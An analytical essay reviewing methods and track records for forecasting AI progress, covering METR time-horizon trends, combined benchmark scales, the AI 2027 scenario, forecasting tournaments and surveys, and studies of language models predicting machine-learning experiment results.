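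*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the general point more convincingly than the single S-curve does. It uses a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and tests four shapes for progress: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fit METR's newer data about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.067 (lower is better), but their forecasts differ greatly. One of METR's researchers objected that the alternatives would fit results going back to 2019 badly. The writer refitted all four to the longer series and still found little difference.

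METR didn't use an S-curve because it had seen no evidence of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. The exponential is a sensible default for forecasts a few months ahead, but for forecasts several years ahead, the choice of curve matters more than how well it fits the data.

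### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues deal with saturation by combining benchmarks instead of relying on one. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. It then finds the values that best predict the scores using

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

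A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one, their scores show how much harder the second is. Models tested only on the hard benchmark can then go on the same scale as models tested only on the easy one. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fix the WinoGrande benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version of this method.

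The method doesn't use release dates, but the best models' capabilities rise in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended this line to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They then converted capabilities into METR's time horizons and got a forecast of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so the 17 weeks seem to include nights and weekends. They give the trend's doubling time as about five months in the text but four in a footnote, and the formula supports four.

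The researchers backtested the trend by extending it from the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. They deliberately chose a difficult time for a trend model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month, and every model that later set a record on the scale was a reasoning model. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is encouraging, but the backtest covers one start date, one year and a single event, the rise of reasoning models.

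The trend also steepened. When the researchers estimated a breakpoint from the data, it fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. By their conversion, those rates correspond to doubling times of roughly six and three months. A forecaster using this scale therefore has to choose which period to extrapolate from, as does one using METR's horizons. Software can flag a possible acceleration, and in simulations it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so someone still has to judge whether a flagged acceleration is real.

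A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse on a benchmark about identifying places from images. Even if a forecast of general capability is right, a forecast for one skill could be badly wrong.

### A backtest for AI agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods of making such forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). One-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating based on people's choices between chatbots' answers, and then use that to predict the benchmark score.

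They backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard and chose the one that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. They used it to forecast how well AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, would perform at the beginning of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted scores of 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents with little specialised engineering.

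Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score around that time, about 81%, so the forecast for the best agents was six points too high. The researchers had worried that it would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models think for longer. Faulty questions may explain the miss, since they can keep scores below 100%, a problem that Ho and colleagues mention for benchmarks in general. Six points is a respectable error for a forecast made almost a year ahead. But the backtest covered ordinary language-model benchmarks rather than agents, so it couldn't show how reliable the method would be for forecasting agents' scores.

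### When the model needs inputs that nobody can measure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will take over AI research. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes this happening very quickly. One milestone in the group's forecasts is an automated coder, an AI system that can do the coding at an AI company. To use METR's trend to predict when this milestone will be reached, forecasters have to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. They can't get that number from METR's data, because no one has yet seen a system reach the milestone.

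People's answers differ widely. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses 125 years of human work as the AI Futures figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had been using three years and cut this to one year in 2026.

A simplified calculation shows how much the choice matters. It starts from the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours in a year. In one column, the horizon doubles every four months. In the other, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as it might if AI were speeding up AI research.

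| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.3 | 37 months | 25 months |
| 3 years | 10.9 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 125 years | 16.3 | 65 months | 33 months |

With steady doubling, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the milestone forward by about six months, entirely because of a changed assumption. If new data from METR shortened the estimated doubling time from five months to four, a three-year requirement would be met about 11 months sooner. An update that made both changes would bring the date forward by about 17 months, with a little over a third of the shift due to judgment. The AI Futures Project's own model is more complicated, but forecasters can separate the two effects in any such model by rerunning it with the new data and the old assumptions, then changing the assumptions one at a time.

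Even the part due to data contains some judgment, since METR's doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR changed its tasks.

The assumption about acceleration has the largest effect. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the required horizon matters much less. Raising it from one year to 125 years adds 28 months if doubling is steady but only eight if it accelerates. A forecaster who is confident of acceleration will therefore expect the milestone soon under almost any requirement. Critics should debate the evidence for acceleration before the requirement.

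The accelerating curve published with *AI 2027* initially rose faster than measured progress. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the curve predicted four hours by the end of 2025. METR measured 42 minutes for Opus 4.5, the best model at that point. The Mythos preview had reached only 3.1 hours by May 2026.

Zvi nevertheless thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier pace. Both claims can be true, because AI may speed up research at shorter time horizons than the scenario assumed. That would be a reason to lower the required horizon, as Kokotajlo did. But METR learned that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so its finding is weaker evidence about an automated coder than about the pace of research.

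### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's main objection, which applies to every forecast built on METR's chart, is that METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work is messier. Using internal company data, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high by this measure.

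METR and *AI 2027* expected some gap, as Naam acknowledges. METR's human testers don't know the codebase or the project, so they take longer than an expert who does, perhaps ten times as long. A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would be a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Naam replies that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the trend models have the wrong slope as well as the wrong starting point, and delaying their forecasts by a fixed amount won't correct them.

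Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) help explain the disagreement. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each task is placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

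The two horizons could diverge because the curve became flatter. The agents improved a lot on long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. The horizons are rough estimates from two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in either group. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, so the difference may be specific to real research work. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will speed up research could reasonably use the 50% horizon, since people can check the results and retry. The 80% horizon, which had barely moved at OpenAI, is the better guide for work that nobody will check.

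## Past forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Researchers can quickly backtest a trend model, but they have to wait to check people's forecasts of AI. Enough time has now passed to check four sets. Forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. They overestimated several other things, including how many AI papers researchers would publish and how much the American public would worry about AI.

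### Benchmarks too low, computing power and papers too high

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and the best forecasters could win money. Metaculus combined the forecasts for each question into one probability distribution, and Prieto scored that distribution as it stood when the question closed.

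To check for bias, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each true answer fell. If the crowd is unbiased, the answers should spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth and half above the median. If they bunch near the top, the crowd has underestimated progress.

Over all 69 questions, the answers spread evenly only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated measures of computing power, such as how much calculation a dollar would buy on the best graphics chips, and the number of papers in various branches of machine learning. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

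Prieto mentions the interpretation that AI does better on tests than in the real world, but has doubts about it because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. One question type used a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and don't train AI models. Another measure, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so they are weak evidence of how well the same crowd would have forecast since then.

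The crowd wasn't very accurate. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat distribution, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better, and a flat distribution scores zero). When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. The true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles, whereas with calibrated forecasts it would fall in that middle range four times as often as below the 10th. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts, and Prieto found no strong evidence that questions resolving in about two years were harder to forecast than those resolving in under a year.

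### Superforecasters missed by more than experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

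| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

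Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions because they expected less change, but the same tendency made them less accurate than the experts on AI.

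Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

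The Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk to trust. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had also given unusually high estimates of the risk from AI, for example, that would have been a reason to take the risk more seriously.

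This is a weak test because a score from 38 questions measures skill imprecisely, which tends to shrink any correlation. The questions also cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting one may not carry over to another. Still, the tournament's short-run results support neither the people who worry about AI nor the people who don't. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

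Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated benchmark scores, but accounts disagree about who did worst. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the site Hypermind made the largest errors, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts made even larger errors than the forecasters. The two accounts may describe different years. According to the 2026 account, machine-learning researchers had improved by the contest's second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

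### A group that expected fast progress

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, most of them recruited through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A group like this was especially likely to overestimate AI progress.

Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

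| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
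| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though perhaps not as good as Epoch AI suggests in its summary. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the corrected score makes the error about twice as large. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

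Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, where they underestimated scores. Some had reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model good at hacking competitions might attract regulators' attention. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents overestimated scores.

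The forecasts missed revenue by more, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. Its $4.7 billion total for the three companies used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year when many respondents assumed it would double or triple.

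The survey's remaining questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI's writer thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the higher rating.

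Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still think human-level machines are far off, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of what such machines would need.

### Forecasts that failed before their deadline

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, is the largest of the four. *Wave 2* (2025) alone has answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of LEAP's questions have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, but results have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

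*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

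Average forecasts don't show how much forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. The Institute hopes to find the panelists who were right about such questions and see what else they believe.

One of the panel's apparent misses may be due to a low starting figure in the survey. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But for what appears to be the same measure, the survey showed them a current value of 2%, about half the later estimate for that date. If so, they were forecasting a doubling, and may have been roughly right, or even too optimistic, about growth.

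### Is Todd's list a fair sample?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, so the list supports his own position. He chose the items himself, and a different selection could have led to a different conclusion.

The most important problem is timing. Todd published in October 2026, when most of the panel's forecasts for 2026 still had more than two months to run. The best score on a benchmark can rise but can't fall, so a forecast of 32% has already failed if the record is 40%, while a forecast of 97% could still prove right until the deadline if the record is 94%. Any list of early failures will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if forecasters make both kinds of error equally often. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading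 AI companies may turn out too high, but it was still open when he wrote.

Todd also simplifies the evidence in favour of his argument at least once. He says most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which AI had already reached in April. That is true of the public's median forecast in the panel's spring survey, but the experts' and superforecasters' medians were both higher than METR's figure for the Mythos preview.

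Todd includes forecasts that weren't too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. The *AI 2027* team estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

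A list that selects forecasts differently gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 4, five of its eleven predictions had been settled, and four of those had failed. Each of the four was too optimistic, forecasting that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human or join the workforce by a date that has now passed. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 2.3% chance.

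The ledger is at least as selective as Todd's list, since people rarely get attention by predicting that little will happen. The grading also differs, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a failure in the ledger, but Todd would count it as nearly right.

Forecasts from tournaments and surveys are better evidence, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. On benchmarks, these forecasts support Todd's claim that "almost everyone underestimated it", although AI Digest's respondents did well on most of them. AI Digest's revenue question also supports the claim. But it is too broad if it includes computing power, research papers and public concern, all of which forecasters overestimated.

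### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

Astral Codex Ten gives an example of forecasters underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters reportedly gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

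On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that OpenAI's proof gives an example in which it doesn't. A fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time. An example of this kind counts as a solution under the official rules of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step.

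Whether the 5% forecast was wrong depends on the question's resolution rule, which Astral Codex Ten doesn't give. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, though with some controversy. If the question required a convincing proof, it has probably resolved "yes", and a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90.

The Clay Institute takes much longer to accept a proof. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, explains that a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then survive two years of scrutiny before the institute considers a prize. No proof announced in 2026 could meet those requirements that year. If the question required the institute's approval, the right probability was close to zero and 5% was slightly too high. As of December 3, according to Daily Baltic's *AI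 helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), nobody had claimed the money, and OpenAI has said it won't.

The wording also matters for how much help AI may have from people. Port reports that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most prestigious of the seven problems, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and the AI later contributed several crucial steps. Port adds that independent mathematicians and a group that checks proofs have confirmed it, but Port's report is a radio commentary, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems, so a joint proof could count, though it might not if the question had been whether AI would solve one by itself.

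The 5% forecast seems to have missed, and other forecasts seem to have missed by more. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

It is less clear that anyone could have done much better in early summer. OpenAI started the project on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved major problems, and the computing cost an estimated $10 million or more. Forecasters could not have predicted from benchmark trends that a company would decide to spend that much on mathematics. One surprise also doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

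### One large miss or the wrong method?

Astral Codex Ten's two explanations for these misses are one large correlated error or a base-rate method that doesn't suit AI. A single error could have been bad luck, but forecasters will keep making the mistake if the method is at fault.

A long list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks when the questions are related. Averaging over n questions works like averaging over n forecasters: if every pair of errors has correlation r, a share (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of one error's variance remains. With m independent questions, the share would be 1/m. The two are equal when

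m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 therefore carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as three independent questions (20/6.7). Adding more questions barely helps, because at this correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent questions. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI questions, so 0.3 is only an illustration. If it were 0.1, the twenty questions would be equivalent to about seven independent ones.

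Suppose that forecasters' answers were too low by an average of 0.7 standard deviations over the twenty questions. If the questions were independent, that average would be more than three standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence of bias. If the questions were so correlated that they gave only as much information as three independent ones, it would be 1.2 standard errors from zero, which an unbiased forecaster could easily get by chance.

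The same point applies to the 2022 tournament, where the experts gave the four AI results 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Three of the four results are benchmark scores for the same generation of language models, and two of the four are about competition mathematics, so all four may reflect one surprise. In that case, the evidence is a single ratio of about 3. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

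Luck explains the misses less convincingly when they continue after forecasters have had time to learn from them. Steinhardt's forecasters were too low in 2021 and again in the follow-up. The tournament's forecasters were too low in 2022. Panelists in August 2025 had seen all of these results and were still too low on FrontierMath and competitive programming. The repeated misses are the best evidence that something is wrong with the method, but they aren't overwhelming evidence. They cover perhaps three separate periods, and an unbiased forecaster would be too low in all three about one time in eight.

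The errors also suggest a problem with the method. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI but better on hydrogen and carbon capture, as expected if they usually assume slow change. An unlucky period for AI would explain why everyone's AI forecasts were wrong, but not why the most cautious forecasters did better on other technologies.

How well base rates work may depend on whether a forecaster uses the current score or the rate at which scores have been rising. In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that simply extended trends did better than individual forecasters. Many of AI Digest's respondents also reasoned from trends, and their benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The Cybench forecast was poor partly because some respondents did not reason from trends.

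Todd blames two mistakes that fit this account. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year will reach 14% after five more years if it keeps gaining two points a year, but about 60% if the odds of success keep doubling. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, though he is judging his own record over less than a year.

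Forecasts that extend a trend can still be wrong. AI Digest's respondents extended the trend in revenue, but revenue then grew much faster than before. This looks more like a surprise to everyone than a fault in anyone's method.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but benchmark forecasts have missed often enough to justify changing how people make them. Forecasters should start from the recent rate of growth, measured in odds, and check that the starting value is up to date. They shouldn't raise every forecast about AI, because that would have made the forecasts of computing power, research papers and public concern even worse.

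## Tests of AI systems predicting AI research

LLM forecasters now match superforecasters on general questions, but superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting AI benchmark scores. Whether machines do better on AI depends on what they are predicting. The result of a single experiment can arrive within minutes, and machines can learn from thousands of past results. Next year's best benchmark score depends on many experiments, how much companies spend, and when they release their models. Machines have only one or two past cases to learn from when predicting a change in the pace of research. Most of the evidence is about single experiments.

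### The result of one experiment

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs to predict how a change to a machine-learning program would affect its score. They used eight small tasks from past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York.

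For each task, the researchers started with a program that had a middling score. Three LLMs each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. Each LLM therefore produced 12 ideas per task, and the total was 288. Each LLM also wrote the code for its own ideas, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

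The forecasting LLMs saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the new code, then predicted the new score. To make tasks comparable, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Their main measure was R², which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the results and 0 if the two are unrelated. They had 269 ideas left after dropping failed runs and unusable answers.

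| Model | R² | Correct direction | Average prediction when the score rose by 1 | Average result when the model predicted a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five did better than random guessing, which would get the direction right half the time. But the test was easier in one way than real research, where every idea is supposed to help. The researchers had asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, so that there would be results in both directions. Someone who knew only which instruction had produced each idea could have got the direction right up to about 74% of the time. The forecasting LLMs didn't have this information, but they may easily recognise a change that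 another LLM expects to do harm.

The last column, R² divided by the fourth column, is the fairer test of whether predictions were too large or too small, because it shows the average result for a given prediction. When Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of one standard deviation, the average rise was about 0.8 standard deviations, so by this measure the predictions were somewhat too large. Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because their predictions were smaller than the results (the fourth column). That doesn't follow, because the largest results are partly luck, and even the best possible predictions would look too small next to them. For a forecaster whose predictions were right on average, the fourth column would equal R². The study collected single numbers and not probabilities, so it can't show whether the models' uncertainty was appropriate.

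Even moderately accurate predictions could save researchers a lot of time. If the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea brings on average √R² (70% for Opus 5.5) of the best idea's gain over an average idea. The best of 12 ideas would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and Opus 5.5's first choice about 1.1. A researcher would get most of the benefit by doing one run instead of 12.

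Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Each task had about 34 ideas, so a few unusual results could explain some of this variation. More reasoning helped the three strongest models (Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.35 to 0.49) but not the other two. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

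The individual experiments were new, so the models couldn't have read the results. But they may have read about what worked in these old contests, and they couldn't do the same for a new kind of AI model. The study also had no human forecasters, and its tasks were tiny compared with training an LLM, where a wrong choice is far more expensive.

### Which of two ideas works better

The test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) included human forecasters as well as an AI system. Forecasters saw two methods from a conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and had to say which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The AI system combined a version of GPT-4.1, which the researchers had trained further on 6,000 older pairs, with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. It was right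 on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as badly.

Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%. The paper calls the untrained models' 52% no better than random guessing, but they may have had some skill that this test hid because their answers were inconsistent.

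For comparison with the system, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs of ideas from their own fields. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a gap that could well be luck. Taking the best person on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, gives 60%. The experts' poor score is more informative than the gap, because it suggests that even specialists find it hard to tell which idea will work.

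Wen and colleagues took several steps to prevent leakage. At least one method in each test pair came out after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The researchers also left the results out of the method summaries. They then tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. People had spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments for each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Accuracy might have been lower than the 77% in the main test because some information had leaked into that test, or because the unpublished ideas were harder to judge, but 33 pairs are too few to tell.

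A forecaster could also do well by exploiting patterns in published papers. Authors usually report that their new method beats the old ones, so always choosing the newer method might work. The researchers found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. They then had an LLM suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favouring more mathematical ideas, and kept the 289 that could be tested properly. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a shortcut would have picked the winner and 69% when it would have picked the loser, so it seems to use such clues a little but not depend on them.

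Its skill came from learning the outcomes of past experiments. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4.1 on explanations it had written, keeping only those that led to correct answers, its accuracy was 48%. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that past results help. It used more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running LLMs, which had taken over 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27. This knowledge could help more than switching models or letting the same model reason for longer.

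AI companies have large private records of this kind, including failed experiments that they never published. Their systems may therefore predict the results of experiments much better than any system available to outside forecasters.

### Whether and when an advance will happen

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict what whole fields would achieve. Its benchmark, CUSP, was built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, when it would happen, and which of four methods would achieve it. In other questions, they had to propose a method themselves.

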